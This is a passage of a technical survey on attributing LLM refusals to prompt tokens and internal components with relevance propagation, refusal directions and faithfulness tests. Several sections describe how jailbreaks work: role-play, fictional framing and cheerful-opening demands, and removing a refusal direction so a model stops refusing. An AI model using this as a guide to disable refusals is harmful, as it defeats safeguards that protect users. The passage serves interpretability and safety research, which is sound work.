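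One drawback is that other refusals count as alternatives. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 60 per cent, "I" 35 per cent and "Sure" 5 per cent, and that "I" would have led to "I can't". The starting gradients are 0.4, −0.35 and −0.05. Seven eighths of the negative weight falls on "I", which also begins a refusal, so the heat map mostly shows why the model chose one wording over another.

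The scores also shrink as the probability of "Sorry" rises. If "Sorry" and "Sure" were the only options and "Sorry" had a probability of 99 per cent, every score would be one hundredth of its value in the contrastive explanation, and "kill" would get 0.03 instead of 3. At 60 per cent it would get 1.2. With only two options, the ranking of the words stays the same, but averaging scores over many prompts would give the most weight to the refusals with the lowest probability.

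### Averaging over many words

A refusal can start in many ways, so another option is to average over a list of typical words. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, define a margin of this kind to study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. At each step $t$ of the response, they calculate

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

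where each $\mu$ is the average of the ten highest logits from a fixed list of compliance or refusal words. A negative margin means that the refusal words have the higher average. Park and colleagues used the margin to monitor models, not to score prompt tokens, but LRP can start from it because it is just a weighted sum of logits. To explain refusal, one would reverse the sign, giving each of the ten refusal words a weight of 1/10 and each of the ten compliance words −1/10.

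The margin helps distinguish refusals from compliance. Park and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak on four models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed jailbreak, the average margin over the first five response tokens ranked the two correctly about 77 per cent of the time. However, in 40 per cent of failed jailbreaks, the margin favoured compliance at the end of the prompt but refusal on average over the response, compared with 8 per cent of successful ones. A heat map for the first word alone could therefore explain a leaning towards compliance when the model went on to refuse.

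Averaging the logits of the listed refusal words can misrepresent how likely the model is to refuse. If one word has a logit of 12 and the other nine each have 2, the average is 3. If all ten have 4, the average is 4, although a refusal word is far more likely in the first case. Using the log of the list's total probability would fix this, but the list may still miss a model's usual phrasing. Park and colleagues found that their margin agreed with measurements of refusal inside the model in 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack, and they attribute the two exceptions to the fixed word lists.

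*Jacobian Scopes* presents three methods, one that explains the logit of a chosen word and two that need no target word. One of these two, Fisher Scope, finds the direction in the model's final vector along which a small change would alter the predicted probabilities most, and measures how strongly each prompt token can move the vector in that direction. This suits cases such as translation, where many continuations are reasonable and any single target word would be arbitrary. Its serious drawback for refusals is that the scores are always positive, so they don't distinguish words that encourage refusal from words that discourage it. Analysts can also start from a direction inside the model that is already linked to refusal, as partial relevance propagation does.

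### From embeddings to a heat map

LXT computes one score per token by adding up the relevances of all the numbers in the token's embedding (2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B). Large positive and negative relevances can cancel in this sum. For example, 50 and −49 add up to only 1.

Adding up only the positive relevances, or their absolute values, would avoid this cancellation but create a worse problem, because the result would depend on the embedding's coordinates, which are usually arbitrary. If all the embeddings were rotated and the model's weights adjusted to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before. In the gradient form, the plain sum would also stay the same, but a sum of positive or absolute values would change. The plain sum also keeps the connection to the explained score.

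Long or rare words often consist of several tokens. In LXT's example about cats and dogs, the relevance for "cats" falls on the piece "ats". Adding the scores of the pieces gives the score for the word, and the same works for phrases and sentences. Averaging the scores would make a word look less important just because the tokenizer split it.

Dividing each token's relevance by the largest value makes heat maps easier to read but removes their scale. Relevances of 0.3 and 0.1 look the same as relevances of 6 and 2, so a prompt that barely affected the explained score can look like one that determined it. An extreme token can also make the others hard to see. If the first token has a relevance of 20 and "kill" has 3, "kill" appears at 0.15 and is barely coloured. Printing the raw relevances and the explained score next to the heat map avoids both problems.

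### Tokens the user did not write

In a chat model, software wraps the user's message in a template, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It often puts a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, before the message. The markers, the system prompt and the message are all input tokens, so any of them can receive relevance.

The last token of the chat template often gets a high score, as the word "my" did in LXT's example, because the model predicts the first word of its reply from that position. This token is the same whatever the user asked, so we can't learn anything specific about the request from a high score on it.

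The first token often stands out too. LXT's developers found that the start-of-text token had negative relevance in the later layers of their example, and they suggest that the model might use it as a scratch pad. In a decoder-only model, however, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every prompt and can't store information about the text that follows. It acts more like a bias that attention heads can use to varying degrees. The token's relevance also depends on the method. On Llama-3.2-1B, Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the logit, gave the start-of-text token high relevance, while AttnLRP concentrated relevance more on the subject of the sentence.

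The same reasoning applies to everything before the user's message. If the system prompt doesn't change, neither do the vectors at its positions. The system prompt can still be relevant to the output, though. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests may well have contributed to a refusal, and its scores then indicate how much the model drew on it for this request.

Removing these tokens from the plot can mislead readers. Suppose the explained score is 12, of which the system prompt receives 6, the template 3 and the user's message 3, including 2 for "kill". If the analyst deletes the system prompt and template and rescales the rest, "kill" becomes the strongest token in the plot, although it accounts for only a sixth of the score. Showing the fixed text as one or two separate totals is better. A contrastive score also helps, because any relevance that the fixed text contributes equally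 to both logits cancels out.

### Relevance that belongs to position

A transformer needs extra information to represent word order. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions of LRP ignore this information and lose the relevance that belongs to it.

The argument is easiest to see in models such as GPT-2, which add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. If an embedding value of 3 is added to a position value of 1, and the sum has a relevance of 4, the ε-rule assigns 3 to the embedding and 1 to the position. An analyst who reports only the embedding's share loses a quarter of the relevance. Bakish and colleagues add the position's share to the token's score.

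Llama and most other recent models use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, they rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart they are. Bakish and colleagues treat each rotation as an additional input. They apply AttnLRP's rule for products, which gives the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query or key. For each token, they then add up the positive relevance of the rotations across all layers and combine the total with the positive part of the ordinary score.

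The argument about lost relevance is weaker here. A rotation is linear, and in the gradient form of AttnLRP the query and key have the same total relevance before and after it, so standard AttnLRP loses no relevance at this step. The issue is instead how to divide credit, because standard AttnLRP gives the words all the credit for an effect that also depends on their positions.

The new scores did slightly better than AttnLRP in tests of whether they rank the important tokens first. The main measure rose from 0.779 to 0.796 on a Llama 2 model trained to classify film reviews, and from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3-8B. The position scores alone reached 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, and Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries an important signal. But these scores come from the relevance of queries and keys, which also depend on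 the words. They may do well because query and key relevance is informative in every layer, whether or not it reflects position.

Much of the improvement also depends on keeping only positive contributions from each layer. Without this step, the measure for film reviews fell to 0.759, lower than with standard AttnLRP. For refusals, this step has a drawback because it discards the evidence against refusing.

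### When a later word is explained

When the word being explained comes later in the response, such as "can't" in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the model's input already includes "I'm sorry, but I". These words make "can't" very likely whatever the user asked, and LRP gives them much of the relevance. It doesn't pass that relevance back to the prompt words that led the model to write "sorry", because the software chose that token in an earlier step, outside the calculation that LRP traces.

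The problem grows with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to explain Qwen3-8B's answers to questions that required finding several facts in a long text. The reasoning received about 80 per cent of the relevance, rising to over 90 per cent as it grew longer. Pan and colleagues also ranked the input tokens alone. The share of key tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26 per cent to below 10 per cent.

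These scores may be correct. Once a model has written "this request is about software, so it is safe", its answer may depend mostly on that sentence. But the scores show only what influenced the answer given that reasoning, and a safety analyst usually also wants to know which words of the prompt led to the reasoning.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, connect the two steps. They explain every generated token or sentence in terms of everything before it, set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to sum to 1. They then follow every path back to the prompt, multiplying the shares along each path and adding the results. Suppose an answer gets 0.8 of its score from a sentence of reasoning and 0.1 each from the prompt words "kill" and "Python", and the reasoning gets 0.9 from "kill" and 0.1 from "Python". The total is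 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 for "kill" and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 for "Python", although the two words have equal direct scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also combines direct and indirect contributions, for models that reason about images.

Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because multiplying them along many paths makes the signs flip and the totals unstable. This is a reasonable technical choice, but it prevents their method from identifying words that made a refusal less likely. Their method also requires a separate attribution for every token or sentence of the response. Pan and colleagues reduce this computation with FlashTrace, which combines the vectors of all the target tokens and explains them together. It then repeats the process for the reasoning tokens that scored highest. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest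 alternative they tested. FlashTrace doesn't use LRP's rules. It measures how much each token contributes to later vectors, and its scores are also never negative.

### Explaining the whole response at once

Instead of tracing paths, an analyst can explain the whole response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_{<t})$$

Explaining a score summed over the whole response counts the prompt's influence on each token at the point where the model wrote it, including tokens in the reasoning. With LRP, the relevance scores from the different positions add up. But the starting gradient is close to zero for tokens the model was sure of, so minor wording choices, such as "help" or "assist", can dominate the sum, while a nearly certain "Sorry" contributes almost nothing. The total also doesn't show which part of the response a prompt word affected.

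*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with near-certain tokens by comparing two runs. The second run keeps the response fixed but replaces all the prompt tokens under study with an end-of-sequence marker. If this lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 99 to 0.1 per cent, its log-probability falls by about 6.9, however small the gradient was in the original run. DeltaTrace then works backwards through the network to divide the total change in $F$ among the replaced tokens.

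At each step, DeltaTrace uses the actual change between the two runs instead of a gradient. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 in the masked run to 0.8 in the original, while the value it multiplies falls from 4 to 2. Their product falls from 2 to 1.6, a change of −0.4. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other, which gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the weight and −2 × 0.65 = −1.3 for the value. These add up to −0.4. The token scores therefore sum exactly to the change in $F$, with nothing lost to bias terms, and they keep their signs.

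The two runs show exactly how much all the replaced tokens mattered together, but each token's share still depends on the rules for dividing that total. The comparison prompt is also full of end-of-sequence markers, unlike anything a user would write. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses a more natural comparison for whole responses by letting one prompt position at a time hold any token in the vocabulary. Another method, ConceptX, scores the meaning of a response instead of its exact words.

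Comparisons between attribution methods depend heavily on the set-up. In a test that required finding two facts in a long text, the top tenth of DeltaTrace's ranking contained 67 per cent of the relevant tokens, compared with 46 per cent for FlashTrace and 21 per cent for AttnLRP. On questions that combine facts from several articles, however, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 42 of 48 cases, one more than DeltaTrace and six more than FlashTrace. On a task of following a chain of variable assignments, Pan and colleagues report that AttnLRP found 21 per cent of the relevant tokens, while Liang and colleagues report 83 per cent with the same model when they explained only the answer and ranked only the tokens in the main passage. A study of refusals therefore needs to report which response tokens it explained and which prompt tokens it ranked, as well as the method it used.

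## Partial relevance propagation

LRP produces relevances at every layer as it runs from a logit back to the prompt, so an analyst can stop at an attention head or a neuron to see how much that component contributed to the output. An analyst can also start in the middle of the network, from an internal quantity linked to refusal. This avoids having to choose refusal words, but it explains the internal quantity rather than the reply.

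### Stopping at a head or a neuron

In their 2019 study of translation, Voita and colleagues propagated relevance from the highest logit at each translation step back to the attention heads in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, and stopped there. They scored each head by summing the relevance of its neurons, dividing by the total for its layer, and averaging over all steps. The scores therefore rank heads within a layer but can't be used to compare the importance of layers.

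In each layer, a few heads scored far higher than the rest. The top head in the first layer attended mostly to the rarest words in a sentence. It spread its attention widely, so a ranking based on how sharply heads focus would have missed it.

To check the ranking, Voita and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty for every active head. They could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lose only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from a starting score of about 30. Heads with clear roles, which LRP had mostly ranked highly, were removed last. This supports the ranking, but some of the remaining heads took on the functions of removed ones during retraining, so the test doesn't show exactly what each head did in the original model.

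More recent studies switch components off without retraining. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) used AttnLRP to look for neurons in Llama 2-7B that matter for a particular language. Switching off the neurons chosen for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37 to 22 per cent, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 36 per cent. However, switching off the Vietnamese neurons also lowered accuracy on an English test from 46 to 35 per cent. Switching off the neurons chosen for Chinese affected the Chinese test less than switching off random neurons did. High relevance identified neurons that the model needed, but did not reliably show which language they were needed for.

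Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, applied the same idea to refusal. The score they explained was the average logit of typical refusal openings minus that of typical compliance openings. They stopped AttnLRP at individual rows of the model's weight matrices, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. They then zeroed the rows that favoured compliance more strongly on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, except those the model needed for ordinary text.

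Zeroing the rows selected with LRP raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal of hateful requests from 49 to 81 per cent. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer lowered it to 27 per cent, so the effect depended on which rows were selected, not just on their depth. The edits aimed at hate and crime also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, and the model refused more of the harmless requests in a difficult over-refusal test.

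Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, also found rows whose removal increased refusal. But its top 1 per cent of rows overlapped with LRP's by only 3 to 6 per cent. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient to change refusal. High-scoring rows can therefore be useful places to intervene even if they are not the only mechanism behind refusal, or the main one.

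### Finding the directions that safety training changed

Relevance propagation that starts at an intermediate layer needs an internal quantity to explain. Earlier work had found a refusal direction in the residual stream. Removing this direction suppresses refusal, and adding it induces refusal. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that a single direction mixes several features, so they looked for separate directions. They developed partial layer-wise relevance propagation (PLRP) to find which tokens activate each one.

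They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless examples, with jailbreaks among the harmful ones. The average harmfulness score of its replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. They then compared each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, at the position of the first generated token. For each layer, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the new activation $x'$ from the old activation $x$:

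$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| x' - (Wx + b) \big\|^2$$

If fine-tuning had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. The matrix $W - I$ therefore describes how the change depends on the prompt, while $b$ describes a shift that is the same for every prompt. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a list of simple changes, from strongest to weakest:

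$$W - I = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term takes the old activation's component along the direction $v_k$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_k$, and adds that amount along $u_k$. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and fine-tuning adds twice the second to the first. Then $v_1$ points along the second coordinate, $u_1$ along the first, and $\sigma_1$ is 2.

Pan and colleagues keep the $v_k$, so their directions describe the features that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to, rather than what the model adds in response. They label each direction by layer and rank, so L14-C1 is the strongest direction in layer 14.

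The directions may depend partly on the software used for the fit. Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so if the researchers used one activation from each of the 2,600 training examples, many different maps would fit the data perfectly, and the result would depend on the software's method for selecting one.

It is also not entirely clear what the supervised version of the fine-tuning taught the model. The main text describes training it to write refusals, while the appendix describes training it to label prompts as safe or unsafe. If the appendix is right, the strongest direction might reflect the labelling task as well as refusal.

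### From a projection to token scores

PLRP measures how far an activation extends along the chosen directions and starts from the squared length of that projection:

$$P_V(x) = \sum_{v \in V} (v^\top x)^2$$

For a single direction, write $a = v^\top x$ for the projection, so that the starting relevance is $a^2$. Calculating a projection is a linear step, so the ε-rule gives each number $x_i$ in the activation a relevance of

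$$R_i = \frac{v_i x_i}{a}\, a^2 = a\, v_i x_i$$

Suppose two numbers contribute 8 and −3, so the projection is 5 and the starting relevance is 25. The first number receives 40 and the second −15. Pan and colleagues then use the AttnLRP rules to propagate relevance back to the prompt tokens. The calculation excludes the layers above the starting point, so the token scores can't show whether those layers used the projection.

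PLRP can also stop at directions in an earlier layer. It rewrites that layer's activation as a combination of its strongest directions plus a remainder, and divides the relevance among them. It then discards the remainder's share, rescales the rest and averages over the training examples. Suppose 10 units of relevance reach layer 14, and one direction receives 1, the other chosen directions together receive 1 and the remainder receives 8. After rescaling, the first direction scores 0.5, although it received only a tenth of the relevance.

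### The tokens behind each direction

Pan and colleagues illustrate the token scores with one prompt they wrote themselves. It combines a role-play as ChatGPT, a fictional study, a harmful subject and an instruction to begin with a cheerful offer of help. The table shows the highest-scoring tokens for four directions in layer 14 and each direction's relevance to L25-C1, the strongest direction in layer 25. Removing L25-C1 made the fine-tuned model stop refusing altogether.

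| Direction | Highest-scoring tokens | Relevance to L25-C1 |
|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 | divisive, ideologies, PT, not | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | Imagine, fictional, hypothetical | −0.108 |
| L14-C5 | Chat, G, PT | 0.094 |
| L14-C6 | happy, help, Imagine | 0.086 |

They interpret L14-C1 as the harmful subject, L14-C2 as a hypothetical setting, L14-C5 as the mention of ChatGPT, and L14-C6 as the demand for a cheerful opening in an imaginary scenario. When they started LRP from the whole layer-14 activation, the top tokens were a mixture of "hypothetical", "divisive", "Imagine" and "promotes". For this prompt, using individual directions helped separate the subject from its framing.

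One prompt is weak evidence for these interpretations, especially as it was built from the features the directions are supposed to represent. Some scores also don't fit the interpretations well. For example, "PT", a piece of "ChatGPT", is among the top tokens for L14-C1, although it has nothing to do with a harmful subject. A stronger test would use randomly chosen prompts and have people who hadn't seen the labels match directions to tokens.

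Pan and colleagues also used PLRP to trace directions from one layer to the next. After the early layers, the strongest direction in each layer received most of its relevance from the strongest direction in the layer before. They take this as a sign that the direction's meaning is fixed early in the model. The residual stream would produce some of this continuity anyway.

### What the squared length hides

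A squared length is the same for projections of 5 and −5, even if one corresponds to refusal and the other to compliance. In the gradient form of LRP, if an analyst explained the projection $a$ itself, the backward pass would start with the gradient $v$. PLRP starts with $a$ times $v$, so it multiplies every token's score by the projection. A negative projection therefore flips the sign of every score and reverses the ranking of the tokens, while a positive one leaves the ranking unchanged.

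A positive PLRP score therefore means that a token moved the projection away from zero, which may be towards refusal or away from it. Suppose the projection is typically 10 for harmless prompts and 7 for harmful ones. A word that lowers it from 10 to 7 makes the prompt's projection typical of a harmful prompt, but the word's score is negative.

The sign seems to matter in practice. Pan and colleagues report that refusal fell as the projection on the strongest direction increased. They also describe two ways of lowering refusal, one that moved this projection towards its values for harmless prompts and one that moved it away from them. Refusal therefore can't depend on the length of the projection alone.

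This makes the −0.108 for L14-C2 hard to interpret. It shows only that L14-C2 tended to shorten the projection on L25-C1. Pan and colleagues take it to mean that a hypothetical setting makes refusal less likely, but that follows only if a longer projection meant more refusal. Averaging over prompts makes the score even harder to interpret, because a feature that always pushes the projection the same way can score positively on some prompts and negatively on others.

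Squaring the projection avoids having to choose a sign for the direction. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine that sign, since reversing both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged. But an analyst can choose it by checking which side refused prompts fall on, and then start from the signed projection. This takes little extra work and gives token scores with a clear meaning.

### Removing a direction

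The strongest evidence for one of the interpretations comes from an experiment in which Pan and colleagues removed L14-C6 from the activations while the fine-tuned model was writing. The model stopped refusing prompts from PAIR, a jailbreak method that often uses an imaginary scenario and asks the model to begin its reply agreeably, but it still refused other kinds of jailbreak. Its perplexity on ordinary instructions, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.59 to 7.32. The original model's was 7.10, so the intervention didn't seriously damage the model.

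This result shows that the model needed L14-C6 to refuse PAIR prompts, but it is weaker evidence that the token scores are accurate. The tokens "happy", "help" and "Imagine" led to a correct guess about which jailbreak to test. But the intervention acts on the direction and does not use the scores, so the result would have been the same if PLRP had ranked the tokens differently. A test of the scores would change the tokens and check whether the projection moves as predicted. Pan and colleagues report that changing high-scoring tokens lowered refusal, but that supports the scores only if changing low-scoring tokens has less effect.

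The experiment also shows that a low average relevance score is not a good reason to ignore a direction. L14-C6 had an average relevance of only 0.086 to the late refusal direction, yet removing it disabled a whole category of refusals. It would have this average if its relevance were 0.86 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest.

Adding a direction can change a model's behaviour through routes that the model doesn't ordinarily use, so the change doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct normally uses a refusal direction in layer 15. They identified the connections between earlier components that build up the projection on this direction, and disabled the 3,000 most important ones. The log-odds of refusal fell from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored only the projection,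 a single number at each token position, and the log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94 per cent of the loss.

This is good evidence that the projection carries most of the refusal signal in that model, at least for this type of damage. The same may not be true of other behaviours. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, replacing the projection accounted for less than a third of the difference the researchers studied, even though steering along the direction worked. An analyst could run the same kind of test on a direction before using PLRP to explain it.

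### Tracing refusal back through attention heads

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, also start from a refusal direction, but they send the direction itself backwards instead of relevance. If a linear layer turns $x$ into $Wx$, the projection of its output on a direction $r$ is

$$r^\top (Wx) = (W^\top r)^\top x$$

The direction $W^\top r$ is therefore the one to look for in the input. Yin and colleagues apply this step to each attention head's output and value matrices, layer by layer, to obtain a direction for each head. These directions depend only on the model's weights and the chosen refusal direction, so they are the same for every prompt. For each head, the score of a token in the prompt is then its attention weight multiplied by the projection of its value vector on the head's direction, measured relative to harmless prompts.

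Unlike PLRP, this method keeps the sign, but it follows fewer paths through the network. Like CP-LRP, it leaves out paths through queries and keys. It also omits the feed-forward blocks and ignores normalisation. As printed, the algorithm doesn't carry the direction along the residual stream, so it follows only paths that pass through an attention head in every layer.

Yin and colleagues used the method on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to compare harmful requests with successful jailbreaks of the same requests. Under the jailbreak, some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less to the refusal direction, while others, mostly in middle layers, contributed more. The words of the original request received similar scores in both groups of heads, but the text added by the jailbreak scored about −1.5 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, measured in standard deviations of the values for harmless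 prompts.

Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers defined the groups. They sorted the heads by whether their total contribution fell or rose under attack, and the token scores add up to that total, so some token scores had to differ between the groups. The useful finding is that the difference came from the added text, not the request. Intervening on the early heads also changed refusal far more than intervening on random heads, so the method did find heads that affect refusal.

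Leaving out the feed-forward blocks may be a serious gap. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much each block's output increases the model's preference for refusal words over compliance words. This preference was higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and in all 18 chat models they studied, the feed-forward blocks contributed more to the difference than attention did. Attention outputs, however, carried clearer information about whether a prompt was harmful. Changing early attention outputs affected refusal substantially less when the researchers restored the later feed-forward outputs to their original values. Attention thus seems to influence refusal largely through the feed-forward blocks.

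The gap is smaller than these results suggest, because Yin and colleagues start from layer 12 or 14. In the chat models, the last quarter of the layers typically supplied about 64 per cent of the feed-forward blocks' positive contribution, and those layers come after the starting point. But earlier feed-forward blocks can still help build the refusal direction, and PLRP includes them, while a method that follows only attention heads leaves them out.

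### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, uses LRP to predict the result of an intervention. The intervention is activation patching: run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. Doing this for every component takes a very large number of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by its gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with $\rho$, the coefficient that LRP uses to turn an activation into a relevance:

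$$\text{RelP}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^\top \rho_n$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for "How do I kill a Python process?" and 4 for the same question with "stop" instead of "kill". If its coefficient for the refusal score is 2, ordinary LRP assigns it a relevance of 10. RelP gives (4 − 5) × 2 = −2, so it predicts that copying the activation from the "stop" prompt would lower the refusal score by 2. Most of the relevance that LRP assigns to the neuron is unrelated to the difference between the two words.

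RelP predicts the results of activation patching, so researchers can check its predictions directly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. The table shows how closely the estimates from attribution patching (listed first) and RelP (listed second) correlated with the activation patching results.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
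|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was better in every case shown here, and often much better. But its correlations for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, were only moderate, which is a concern for using it on larger models. The experiment used no special rule for attention. The improvement came from the rules for normalisation, activation functions and gated layers, so the experiment doesn't help decide between CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

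Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, combined the two sets of rules, treating attention weights as constants but dividing relevance equally in gated layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when the researchers replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and usually gave better results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used the same rules but calculated the coefficients on the altered prompt, rather than on the original as Arora and colleagues did, to predict the effect of copying activations from the original prompt into the altered one. This can change the scores, since the coefficients depend on the activations.

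RelP works best with pairs of prompts that match token for token. Such pairs are easy to write for verb forms but harder to find for real refusals. Arora and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the second prompt with zero as the baseline for each activation. The formula then reduces to the activation times its coefficient, which is ordinary LRP stopped at a neuron.

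## How faithfulness is measured and how relevance propagation scores

Ordinary token scores are harder to check than RelP's predictions, because a score of 3 for "kill" doesn't mean that removing "kill" would lower the refusal score by 3. Researchers therefore test indirectly whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used. AttnLRP has done well on most of these tests with Llama-type models, but other methods beat it on some tasks, and the tests themselves have weaknesses.

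### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map is plausible if it highlights the words a person would expect, and faithful if it highlights the words that affected the output. Suppose a quirk of training makes a model refuse any request that mentions Python. A faithful heat map for "How do I kill a Python process?" would highlight "Python", and many readers would think the method had failed. A heat map that highlighted "kill" would be more convincing but wrong. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that agreement with a reference doesn't show that the highlighted sentences influenced what the model wrote.

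People also disagree about what a heat map explains. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, two annotators used three categories to judge whether heat maps and graphs of relevance flow explained models' mistakes. At first they agreed on 71 per cent of the instruction-following cases but only 47 per cent of the programming cases. After discussing the criteria, they agreed on 88 per cent of the programming cases.

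### Correlation with leave-one-out

The most direct test of faithfulness compares attribution scores with leave-one-out (LOO) scores. A token's LOO score is the drop in the score being explained when the researcher removes only that token. The test measures the correlation between the two sets of scores, using either their values or only their ranks.

Rank correlation can be misleading, because most tokens in a long prompt hardly matter and their order is mostly noise. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, had a similar problem when they compared their method, LTP, with activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation for sizes was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39. When they left out the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, the rank correlation rose to 0.905.

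LOO tends to miss redundant words, which also affects the test. Suppose the refusal score is 6 if a prompt contains "kill", "attack" or both, and 0 if it contains neither. If the prompt contains both, removing either one leaves the score at 6, so each word gets an LOO score of zero, even though removing both would lower the refusal score by 6. Attributing 3 to each word would be sensible, but the test would count it as an error. If the model needed both words to refuse, each would get an LOO score of 6, and the two would add up to twice the refusal score they are supposed to explain.

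Harmful requests often refer to their subject more than once, so redundancy is probably common in refusals. Removing many random combinations of text helps only partly. ContextCite, for example, fits a linear model to the results of such removals, but *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is still sensitive to redundancy. A linear model gives each piece of text a fixed effect, so it can't represent a case where either of two words is enough on its own. When LRP and LOO disagree, as the next section describes, LOO may therefore be the one that is wrong.

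### Perturbation curves

Perturbation curves avoid part of this problem because the researcher doesn't put the tokens back. The test has these steps:

1. Rank the tokens by their attribution scores.
2. Remove or replace the token with the highest score, run the model and record the explained score.
3. Continue down the ranking until no tokens are left.
4. Start again with the full prompt and remove the tokens in the opposite order.

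If the ranking is good, the explained score should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens go first and slowly when the least relevant go first. For a prompt of four tokens, the results might look like this:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The usual summary is the area between the two curves:

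$$A = \int_0^1 \big(f_{\text{least first}}(q) - f_{\text{most first}}(q)\big)\, dq$$

Here $q$ is the fraction of tokens removed. In the example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 4.5. A random ranking gives about zero on average, and reversing the ranking gives −4.5. The difference between the curves is more informative than either curve alone. If a model is so fragile that removing any word ruins its prediction, both curves fall quickly for every ranking, so the area between them stays small.

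In the example with "kill" and "attack", a method that ranks both words at the top does well on this test. Removing the first word changes nothing, but removing the second lowers the score to zero.

Some researchers measure comprehensiveness, the effect of removing the important tokens, and sufficiency, how well the important tokens alone preserve the output. Jantsch and colleagues call their versions disruption and recovery. Both pairs are essentially the same two curves, since keeping only the top tokens means removing the least relevant ones first.

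The area depends only on the order of the tokens, so a method can do well even if its token scores don't add up to the score being explained. LTP did best in all of Jantsch and colleagues' token tests, yet the sum of its token scores missed the explained logit by a normalised error of 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. Good perturbation curves support the claim that "kill" mattered more than "process", but not that "kill" accounted for a quarter of the logit.

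### The 2024 results for AttnLRP

When Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024, they measured the area between the curves for Llama 2 7B on two tasks, classifying film reviews and predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
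| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |

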